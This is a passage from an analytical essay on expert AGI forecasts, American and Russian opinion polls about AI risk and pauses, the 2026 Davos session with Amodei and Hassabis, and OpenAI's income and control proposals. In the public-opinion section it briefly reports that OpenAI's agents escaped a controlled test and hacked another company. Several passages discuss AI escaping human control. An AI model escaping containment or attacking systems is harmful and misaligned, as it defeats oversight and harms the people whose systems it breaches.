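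The questions also appeared in different contexts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore already spent several minutes thinking about the hard cases. Also, only respondents to the HLMI questions were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Those who answered about jobs could allow for wars and bans, which would make their dates later.

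The averaging may have added some decades too. When a respondent wrote "never", Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents answers "never". The averaged curve can then reach 50 percent only when the remaining respondents, taken together, reach

0.5 / (1 − *s*).

If *s* were 30 percent (an invented figure), the others would have to reach 71 percent first. So the 2116 date may reflect a split between researchers who expect full automation within decades and those who don't expect it at all, rather than the view of a typical researcher.

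The question about full automation of labor explicitly excluded adoption, so slow adoption by businesses, a popular explanation, does not account for the gap. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, but the question asked only whether the machines "could be built", which if anything should have produced an earlier date. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and considered adoption anyway, in which case they weren't answering the question as written.

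Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. The replies explain fairly well how honest and intelligent people could give such different dates, but they don't show that both dates could be right. Most questions went to random subsets of respondents, so the gap is between group averages and doesn't show that any one researcher held contradictory views. But because the assignment was random, the people who said 2047 would probably have given much later dates if they had been asked the other question. This suggests that most of them had no settled view of what full automation would involve. The dates don't show whether they had thought about families, schools or politics afterwards.

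The researchers most often named computer and mathematical work as the last to be automated (91 mentions), followed by science (77), health care (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sport (39). They may be right that their own kind of work is unusually hard to automate. Or they may simply know a computer scientist's work in more detail than a nurse's. If so, their pictures of other people's lives after AGI probably lack detail too.

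### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

Grace and colleagues stress that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tries to correct for this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month, it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

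The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

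The condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a median date of 2050. The forecaster's chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The forecaster therefore thinks AGI will probably not exist by 2050, although a headline could truthfully give 2050 as the median.

The superforecasters and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 both gave 2047, but this is also a coincidence. HLMI includes physical tasks, such as wiring a house, most of which LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out. The superforecasters' date also applies only if AGI arrives this century, so they were more doubtful than the researchers had been three years earlier, even though their target was arguably easier.

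For another LEAP figure, the institute asked panelists what percentage of their colleagues would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23 percent. The first version of the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. According to a note to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute restored the original wording after criticism from a blogger called titotal. An expected share of colleagues is different from a probability. If every panelist were certain that exactly 23 in 100 colleagues would choose the rapid scenario, the average would still be 23 percent, but every panelist would also be certain that most colleagues would choose something else.

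In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, recent results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The panelists disagree widely. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expect AI to solve at least 60 percent of the problems in a hard programming benchmark by 2030, well above the median forecast.

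The AI Impacts respondents may have been too cautious about mathematics as well. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel within about ten years, but not to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics until around the middle of the century. Grace and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. Contest problems have known solutions, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast for unsolved problems was too late. Some errors were in the other direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016, respondents in 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

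Better forecasts would help people decide how urgently to prepare, but not what to prepare for. For example, the institute asked its LEAP panel what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies would have no more than a year's experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expected the share to stay close to its present low level, and some panelists named AI as a reason.

Suppose a panelist predicts that the share will be 3 percent in 2040 and is exactly right. She would get full marks under a scoring rule, but her forecast is equally compatible with three different futures. Young programmers might start at small firms and move to large ones at thirty, in which case the education system hardly needs to change. They might study until they are 28, in which case somebody has to pay for six more years of university. Or they might live with their parents and give up on the profession,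 in which case the large companies will run out of senior engineers around 2060, unless machines have replaced those engineers too.

This is one reason Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Planners can use a forecast to decide which scenarios to take seriously, but someone still has to describe how people would live in them.

### What the questionnaires leave out

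For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked both groups the same questions about AI systems that can feel, or experience the world from a point of view of their own. The median researcher gave such systems a 25 percent chance of existing by 2034 and a 70 percent chance by 2100. The Pew Research Center has also compared experts with the public.

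They then asked how people should live alongside such systems. Large majorities of both groups agreed that the systems should treat others well and answer for their actions. Both groups were least willing to give them autonomy, or civil and political rights such as citizenship and the vote. More of the public (49 percent) than of the researchers (35 percent) supported what the survey called computing rights, such as access to energy and regular updates. But 41 percent of the public, compared with 17 percent of the researchers, thought developers should never choose to build such systems.

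Dreksler and colleagues asked about the society that would follow, which most surveys don't do, but the answers only show respondents' attitudes. A respondent can agree that a feeling machine should be accountable without knowing how a court would punish one, or whether switching it off for a year would count as prison. They also asked only about AI that can feel. A superintelligence that feels nothing could change ordinary life just as much, and the questions about rights would not apply to it.

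In the spring 2026 wave of its LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, make difficult decisions, form meaningful relationships and think creatively. Panelists who expect relationships to suffer may have different reasons. Some may think people will prefer to talk to machines, and others that people will lose the workplaces where they used to meet. A town could respond to the second problem by opening clubs and workshops, but these might not help with the first.

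Other subjects are missing altogether. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor Grace and colleagues report having asked their respondents:

- where people without paid work would get an income, and who would decide how large it was;
- who ought to own or control the machines;
- what schools should teach children whom no employer may ever need;
- how people would fill their days and earn one another's respect;
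- what respondents had already changed in their own lives, or what event would make them do so.

The scenarios in the AI Impacts survey touch on the first, second and fourth of these questions, but respondents could only say how worrying each scenario was. The last question would be the most revealing because it is the only one about a plan.

There are good reasons to leave these things out. Questionnaires need to be short, keeping a question the same from 2016 to 2024 shows how opinion has changed, and numbers are easier to average than descriptions. But AI Impacts added several new questions in 2023, and it already let respondents write in the occupation they expected to be automated last. It could use a similar text box to ask how a family of four with no earnings would pay its rent in the year after full automation. Two readers could independently sort the replies into those that only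 named a source of money, those that also explained who would provide it and why, and those that did neither.

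## Opinion polls of the public

In extending his charge to the general public, Rosenberg guessed how people would answer if asked whether AI concerned them. Pollsters have asked many thousands of people similar questions. They polled especially often in the United States in September and October 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears for humanity's survival, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace.

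### Six American polls

Most Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but the share depends on how strong a claim they are asked to accept. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned.

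In Politico's poll, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September how great they thought the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought it would almost certainly do so, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the combined 63 percent as "about two-thirds".

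A month later, in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos published on 21 October, 33 percent of Americans said that the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). In Politico's poll, which asked a different question, 37 percent had chosen one of the two strongest answers. Such similar results would be unlikely if people were answering at random.

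Extinction was still the least common of the five fears that ABC News reported. The others were hacking of secure computer systems (73 percent saw a high risk), the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent) and rising inequality (54 percent).

The 62 percent result is the most relevant to Rosenberg's argument, because he predicted that people would come to trust their assistants over their own thoughts. Almost twice as many Americans saw a high risk of this kind of dependence as saw a high risk of extinction. Because the item ended with "without AI", respondents were judging whether people would forget how to decide for themselves, not whether machines would take decisions away from them by force. Among people under 50, 67 percent saw a high risk, as did majorities of Democrats (68 percent), independents (63 percent) and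 Republicans (55 percent). On inequality, by contrast, Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to see a high risk.

Many people say they share this fear of relying on AI when a survey lists it, as AI researchers did with the worry about meaning. But a respondent who ticked "high risk" may have been thinking of someone who can't write an essay without a chatbot, and may never have considered what it would be like to rely on a machine for every important choice.

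Americans also worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own, so a perfectly aligned AI would remove only the smaller worry. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 percent). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, likewise found that most respondents worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried about people using the models to harm others.

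The polls broadly agree on policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll for which NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control and to protecting workers. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September. Seventy-three percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said slowing development would be a good thing.

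The Reuters poll also found that half of respondents were not sure whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society, or didn't answer, while 39 percent said the impact was negative and 11 percent said it was positive. When ABC News asked a similar question a month later, 57 percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, leaving almost nobody undecided. The questions weren't identical, but opinion can't have firmed up that much in a month, so many of the people who took a side for ABC News would probably have told Reuters that they weren't sure. People who were unsure may still have been following the news, since 69 percent of the Reuters sample said they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

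### Four answers about a pause

Support for at least a temporary stop to AI development ranges from 30 to 68 percent. Common Dreams reported the highest figure, from a Data for Progress poll that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill in Congress. A year earlier, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found almost the same level of support among 1,509 adults.

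| Poll | Date | What people were choosing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | For or against a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% |
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | For or against a temporary pause that "some experts have proposed" | 67% |
| Politico | September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risk, or continue | 48% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | One of four speeds, including a stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% |

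Question wording is a better explanation for the difference between the Verasight and Politico results than a collapse in support for a pause in a year when AI companies themselves began asking for slower development. Verasight's question mentioned experts and stronger regulations, which made it easy to agree with. Quinnipiac offered the middle option of slowing development down, which 47 percent of respondents chose. Another 30 percent wanted to stop development, so 77 percent in total wanted it to slow or stop.

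Most people therefore seem to have a real preference for slower AI development but no settled idea of how much slower it should be. In the CBS News poll, likewise, most respondents wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. A person could hold both views if she expected China to slow down too, perhaps under a treaty, but CBS News doesn't report whether respondents expected this.

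In Politico's results, 22 percent of all respondents didn't know whether to pause, compared with 16 percent on the right and 13 percent on the left. Public First sorted respondents by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, so the people it could not place on either side, including those who hadn't voted, must have been undecided far more often. If they made up a third of the sample (an invented share), about 37 percent of them would have been undecided.

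Pollsters can test whether people keep an opinion after hearing an objection to it. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Most of the policy questions in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) pair each option with the strongest objection to it and make respondents choose. Respondents therefore have to weigh a rule against its drawbacks, which takes at least some thought beyond liking or disliking it. But the questions are about how to regulate AI, so even a careful answer is little evidence of how the respondent imagines living with it.

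### What has changed since 2023

Americans disliked the idea of superintelligence well before the events of 2026. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned YouGov to survey 1,118 people, and Vox reported that 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Two-thirds wanted to limit how powerful AI models could become, even if American companies fell behind China as a result, while 14 percent disagreed. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, also found 63 percent support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI in its 2023 surveys. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation, and that most did not support developing human-level AI until someone could show it was safe and controllable.

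Organisations that want tighter rules on AI paid for several of these surveys and chose the questions, but pollsters that don't campaign on the issue have found similar pessimism. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 42 percent of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, and 18 percent expected a positive one. About a third expected equal amounts of good and bad, which was also the most common answer in the Elon canvass of experts.

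In a comparison published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the following twenty years. Sixty-four percent of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 39 percent of experts. The comparison doesn't show which group had thought harder about the question. Experts who work with AI every day may have a better understanding of what it can do, but a warehouse worker may know more about what happens to a town when its biggest employer leaves.

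Opinion of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, at least on some subjects. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated an April 2025 question about AI in education. The share expecting more harm than good had risen from 54 to 64 percent by March 2026, and the share with no opinion had fallen from 15 to 9 percent. Attitudes have moved in both directions since ChatGPT appeared, however. Gallup (2026) found that they improved for two years before cooling in 2026, most sharply among young adults.

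Any effect of the alarming events of summer and September 2026 is harder to see. In YouGov (2026), a survey that ended on 1 June, 65 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in late September. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good in daily life got almost the same result in September as in March. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could be chance. The events may have only confirmed the worries people already had.

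Some apparent changes in public opinion come from changes in the survey questions. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, AI entered the top ten American fears for the first time in Chapman University's annual survey, which 1,221 adults answered in April 2026. AI's harm to politics ranked third, with 51.9 percent afraid or very afraid of it, and its harm to the economy ranked seventh. But Chapman had never asked specifically about AI before, so these fears might have ranked just as high in 2025.

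In Russia, the magazine Naked Science and the polling firm Russian Field asked 1,800 adults a narrower question between 3 and 6 November 2026, whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent called them justified, although the two answers it counts, 18 and 41 percent, add up to 59. Another 31 percent called the fears exaggerated. Worry rose with age, from 49 percent of those under 30 to 68 percent of those over 60, whereas in the American polls by ABC News and AP-NORC, younger adults were more negative. The questions differ too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast suggests that American results may not represent public opinion elsewhere.

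### Can AI be too clever to control but never cleverer than people?

YouGov gave 1,770 American adults a set of predictions for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025 and asked how likely each was. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) lists the shares who answered "somewhat" or "very" likely:

- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence: 61 percent.
- AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can: 64 percent.
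- AI will become so advanced that it helps to solve problems such as cancer and climate change: 60 percent.
- AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it: 63 percent.
- AI will destroy humanity: 53 percent.

The first and fourth predictions look incompatible, but majorities called both of them likely. To see how many people must have done so, imagine 100 respondents. Sixty-one said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, so 39 did not. Sixty-three said it would probably become too advanced to control. Even if all 39 were among those 63, another 24 people would have to come from the first group. In general, if *a* percent accept one statement and *b* percent accept another, the percentage who accept both is at least

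*a* + *b* − 100.

The overlap here is at least 24 percent (61 + 63 − 100), or 23 percent allowing for rounding, and at most 61 percent. If people's answers to the two questions were unrelated, it would be about 38 percent (0.61 × 0.63).

At least about a quarter of the respondents, then, apparently expected AI to be too clever to control and yet never cleverer than people. The political scientist Philip Converse offered an explanation for answers like these in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Interviewers had asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People changed their answers so haphazardly that the results fitted a model in which a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and made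 one up because an interviewer had asked.

Survey respondents seem likely to form their opinions about superintelligence on the spot, because few people have to decide anything about it in an ordinary week and a survey gives them only a few seconds. A respondent may agree with the first statement because she remembers a chatbot's silly mistake, then agree with a later one because she remembers a film about killer robots. Majorities accepted all five predictions, whether reassuring, hopeful or catastrophic, which is suspicious because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

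A later poll casts particular doubt on the finding that 53 percent expected AI to destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which only 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Registered voters differ from adults as a whole, but that can hardly explain a figure half as large when opinion of AI was, if anything, getting worse.

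Still, a careful person could have called both of the conflicting predictions likely. Suppose she has no idea how far AI will go, and gives a 45 percent chance that it stays below human intelligence for good, a 45 percent chance that it escapes control, and 10 percent to everything else. If "somewhat likely" means "it could well happen" to her, she will choose it for both predictions. She would contradict herself only if she reserved the phrase for chances above 50 percent, because two outcomes that exclude each other can't both be that likely.

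The two predictions may be compatible. A system no smarter than a good engineer could still be impossible to control if ten million copies of it worked day and night. Some respondents may have had a similar scenario in mind, though probably not a quarter of the country.

Christopher Achen made a similar criticism of Converse's evidence in 1975. He argued that vague questions could produce much of the instability, since a person with steady views may interpret the same question differently on different days. "Surpass human intelligence" is vague enough to have this effect because it doesn't specify which abilities count, and calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago.

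The overlap is therefore good evidence that many people judged each statement separately, but weak evidence that they had never thought about the subject. A pollster could find out more by asking the same people again six months later and comparing their answers, since Converse also compared the same people's answers over time. Another option is to ask people to divide 100 points among mutually exclusive outcomes, as Müller and Bostrom did with experts. The uncertain woman could then answer 45, 45 and 10 without contradicting herself.

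### Worry without urgency

In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both.

Voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to consider it one of the country's main problems. About 7 percent of them did (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of the others (4 out of 73).

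The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh. A voter with two choices may pick the cost of living because her rent is due on Friday, and still care a great deal about extinction. She may also think that no politician would do anything useful about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle it well. But it is hard to believe that many of these people had asked what their own answer would mean for their children. On this reference's scale they had an attitude, but for most of them it seems to have been unconnected to their other political concerns.

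The same distance appears in polls about work. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Only 30 percent of employed adults worried that it could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that people seemed less willing "to picture themselves on the losing end" than to predict a tougher market. Quinnipiac had found the same pattern a year earlier.

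Workers who answer this way aren't necessarily deceiving themselves. If AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, the 70 percent of Americans who predict fewer jobs would be right, but four in five workers would still keep theirs. Many workers told CBS News that AI would make their own work easier but reduce the number of jobs overall, and both could easily be true.

This reasoning fails once machines can do nearly everything better than people, because hardly anyone's skills would then protect their job. People who expect to keep their jobs are probably imagining a better version of today's AI. Most polls encourage this by using the term "AI" without specifying how powerful it is. An earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to the prospect of machines replacing most workers. BusinessWorld reported that 71 percent of respondents were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently.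 The question covered only whether respondents were concerned, not where people would get the income they would need if work disappeared.

### Descriptions of life with AI

A few surveys cover human life more directly. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that far more Americans expected AI to worsen than to improve people's ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) asked about the same abilities and found that majorities were negative about both. Respondents were more evenly split on solving problems and making difficult decisions. The public seems more worried about relationships than about competence. Rosenberg, who expects people to feel outmatched, might not have predicted this.

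Pew's respondents were more open to AI in weather forecasting and drug development than in religion or matchmaking, where most opposed a role for it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked people to assume that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 percent wanted to rely on both, 14 percent on a human alone and 3 percent on AI alone.

This last result is a little evidence about life after AGI. If people still want a human involved when the machine is better, some people will continue to be paid mainly because they are human. A radiologist could become someone who explains the result and takes responsibility for it. But Quinnipiac didn't mention price in its question. If the scan cost $30 with AI alone and $400 with a radiologist (invented prices), many of the 81 percent might choose the AI alone.

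The best evidence of how people describe their views on AI in their own words comes from Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026). The polling firm asked 1,087 American adults open-ended questions about AI between 23 March and 3 April 2026, recorded their spoken answers and sorted the transcripts. A third of respondents were "concerned but mixed". Their most common worries were missing regulation, lost jobs, and misinformation and deepfakes, which is close to the list Rosenberg expected to hear.

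Slingshot found that the answers about jobs were among the most personal in the survey, because people talked about their own work and households. Most were afraid. Some called for regulating AI, and a smaller group thought it was already too late to stop it. A 79-year-old Michigan woman argued that if AI eliminated half of entry-level office jobs, there would be mass unemployment, and the whole economy would collapse because robots don't buy consumer goods.

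Like Nora's guess about property tax, her answer reaches the third level of the scale. It may well be wrong, because the owners of the machines would have more to spend, and a government could tax those owners and send everyone a cheque. Slingshot's questions were about the present and near future of AI, so the survey doesn't show how many people could give an answer like hers about a world with superintelligence.

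The Associated Press interviewed some of the participants in the AP-NORC poll. One of them, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that he can picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, loading and unloading. He expects he could lose his own job, and adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Like the AI company employee whom Teslo met in San Francisco, he sees a future he doesn't want and thinks he can't change it.

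Theusch imagines what will happen to the trucks, but he doesn't say what will happen to the drivers, or to the diners and motels that depend on them. At 58, he may not need a plan himself, because he could retire before the trucks replace him. A 28-year-old driver who expected the same future would have good reason to learn another trade, if he could think of one that machines wouldn't also take over.

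None of the poll results above shows whether people have changed their savings, studies or careers because of what they expect from AI. The policy questions don't show this either, because respondents can support a pause without changing anything in their own lives. Quinnipiac or Pew could ask whether people had made any large decision differently in the past year because of AI, and then ask what the decision was. The second question would be essential, since some of these decisions would not be preparation for superintelligence. For example, a paralegal who takes a course in using chatbots to get promoted has changed her plans because of AI, but she still expects paralegals to have jobs.

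## The Davos session and what AI companies say

On 20 January 2026, the heads of two AI companies spent half an hour on stage in Davos discussing "The Day After AGI". They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked the questions.

In the World Economic Forum transcript, she remarks at the start that the title is perhaps "slightly getting ahead of ourselves", and asks about timelines. Later she admits that they ought to be discussing the day after, but asks instead whether AI will soon improve itself without human help. A rough word count by subject gives these shares:

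| Subject | Share of the words |
|---|---|
| Safety and other risks | 30% |
| Competition between companies and between countries | 20% |
| Timelines and self-improving AI | 20% |
| Jobs and economic policy | 15% |
| The risk of a public backlash | 7% |
| Meaning and daily life | 3% |

The welcome makes up most of the remainder. Some answers covered several subjects, so the larger shares could be a few percentage points off. The share for meaning is more certain because it comes from a single passage of about 150 words by Hassabis. Amodei didn't speak about meaning or daily life.

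### What the two men expect

Amodei stood by his forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. He also thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. He pointed out that the two forecasts seem inconsistent, since such an AI could do all of the entry-level jobs. He explained that replacing people takes time and that labor markets adapt, as they did when farm workers moved into factories and later generations into offices. He worries that AI will advance too fast for labor markets to adapt this time.

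He didn't say what would happen to people who found no new job. He came closest when he said he could foresee his own company, Anthropic, needing fewer junior and mid-level staff. He said the company was thinking about how to deal with that "in a sensible way".

Hassabis expected the next five years to resemble earlier technological changes, in which some jobs disappeared and new, perhaps more meaningful ones replaced them. He would tell undergraduates to become extremely good with AI tools, which might help them more than a traditional internship. After AGI, though, he said "we would be in uncharted territory". He thinks AGI is five to ten years away, so his advice may no longer apply by the time a twenty-year-old turns thirty.

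Minton Beddoes then asked whether governments understood the scale of the change. Hassabis answered that nowhere near enough work was going on, and that he was constantly surprised by how few economists were thinking about what happens after AGI. He said there might be ways to share the new wealth more fairly, but he didn't know whether the right institutions existed. He said that bigger questions, about meaning and purpose, kept him up at night, and that the economics might be easier to solve than "what happens to the human condition".

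Hassabis had considered the day after AGI by Rosenberg's own test, because he raised something very close to identity when asked about governments. But his answer was short. He said people already do many things that have little to do with money, from extreme sports to art, so he was optimistic that they would find meaning in more sophisticated versions of these and in exploring the stars.

His examples show that people can care deeply about unpaid activities, but not that these activities can replace work, because most climbers and amateur painters also have a job or a pension, and often a family that relies on them. Early retirees, heirs and lottery winners would be a closer comparison because they already don't need to earn a living. Researchers could ask how many of them flourish and how many miss being needed.

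Both men said they would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline to Amodei's. When Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce.

Amodei also talked about two of his essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what AI could do for people, such as curing cancer and eradicating tropical diseases. He said he had written this hopeful essay first only because it was "easier and more fun to write". He previewed *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), then unpublished, as a battle plan against five kinds of risk: autonomous systems that escape control, misuse by individuals, misuse by states, economic disruption, and risks nobody has thought of yet.

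Amodei framed his remarks with a question from the film *Contact*, in which a candidate to meet the aliens says she would ask them how they survived their technological adolescence. That question doesn't cover how to live as an adult, which an adolescent who survives still has to decide. Of the dangers Amodei named on stage, economic disruption affects ordinary households most directly.

### OpenAI on income and working hours

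OpenAI has published more specific proposals about work and income. In April 2026 it released a twelve-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which it called "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI proposes that:

- a public wealth fund should invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens;
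- governments should raise taxes on capital gains at the top, and tax sustained AI-driven profits and automated labor;
- companies that keep and train their workers should receive incentives linked to wages;
- employers and unions should test a 32-hour week at full pay, and make it permanent if productivity holds up.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI urges grid, safety net spending to prepare for AI-driven changes*, the paper also proposes that governments measure how AI affects wages and unemployment, and offer more benefits or training once the figures pass thresholds set in advance. The extra support would start only after people had begun to lose income, but a finance ministry could check the thresholds with statistics it already collects.

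Under the proposal for shorter hours, an employee who works 32 hours instead of 40 has to produce 25 percent more per hour (40 / 32 = 1.25) to keep total output the same. AI tools might well make that possible for a bookkeeper like Nora. However, OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they use AI. If such a system could do all of Nora's work for less than her wage, her employer would have no commercial reason to pay her for even one day a week. The shorter week is therefore an answer for the years before superintelligence, although OpenAI presents its paper as preparation for superintelligence itself.

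The wealth fund would still make sense in a world without wages, but OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance it. In July, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that OpenAI had offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares to start the fund. Suppose, using round figures, that OpenAI were worth $1 trillion and the fund earned 4 percent a year. A 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion and earn $2 billion a year, or about $6 for each of 340 million Americans. Paying everyone $10,000 a year would require a fund 1,700 times as large. Other companies could contribute, and the shares might become far more valuable if superintelligence arrived. Still, the offer leaves largely open how people would live without wages.

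Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said when the April paper came out that it was "simply not good enough to wave your hands" about what was coming without proposing solutions. On 4 November, the day after Democrats won control of Congress, he published an agenda for the 2028 presidential election. Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* lists its economic measures as tax incentives for workers who learn AI skills, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing. Lehane accepts that some work will disappear but rejects the idea that a society without work is inevitable, according to Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center*.

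Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that nothing in this agenda would require companies to share their gains with workers or bear the cost of replacing them. She suggested corporate tax reform and incentives for keeping human workers. OpenAI had proposed versions of both in April.

### OpenAI on meaning and control

OpenAI gives much less space to what people would do with their lives. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that "most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today", but describes this level of flourishing as "currently difficult to imagine". He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rejected the goal of automating everything because it would be "unfulfilling" as well as dangerous, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026)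 published in June has headings for the economic transition, model safety, young people, education, deepfakes and energy, but none for meaning or purpose.

OpenAI's staff have gone further under their own names. In August the company opened *Intelligence Age*, a series of essays on "the next economy". In October Asirvatham and Mokski, in *The future of the firm*, asked whether AI would give workers more or less agency, whether firms would shrink, and whether pay would become more unequal. These questions bear much more directly on ordinary work than most of what Amodei and Hassabis discussed. Asirvatham and Mokski state that the views in the essay are their own, not the company's.

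On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose this because even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* explains. The proposal goes beyond safety in the narrow sense to the kind of society OpenAI wants, because it rules out a benevolent AI that governs well, which Teslo's acquaintance in San Francisco had been ready to accept. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

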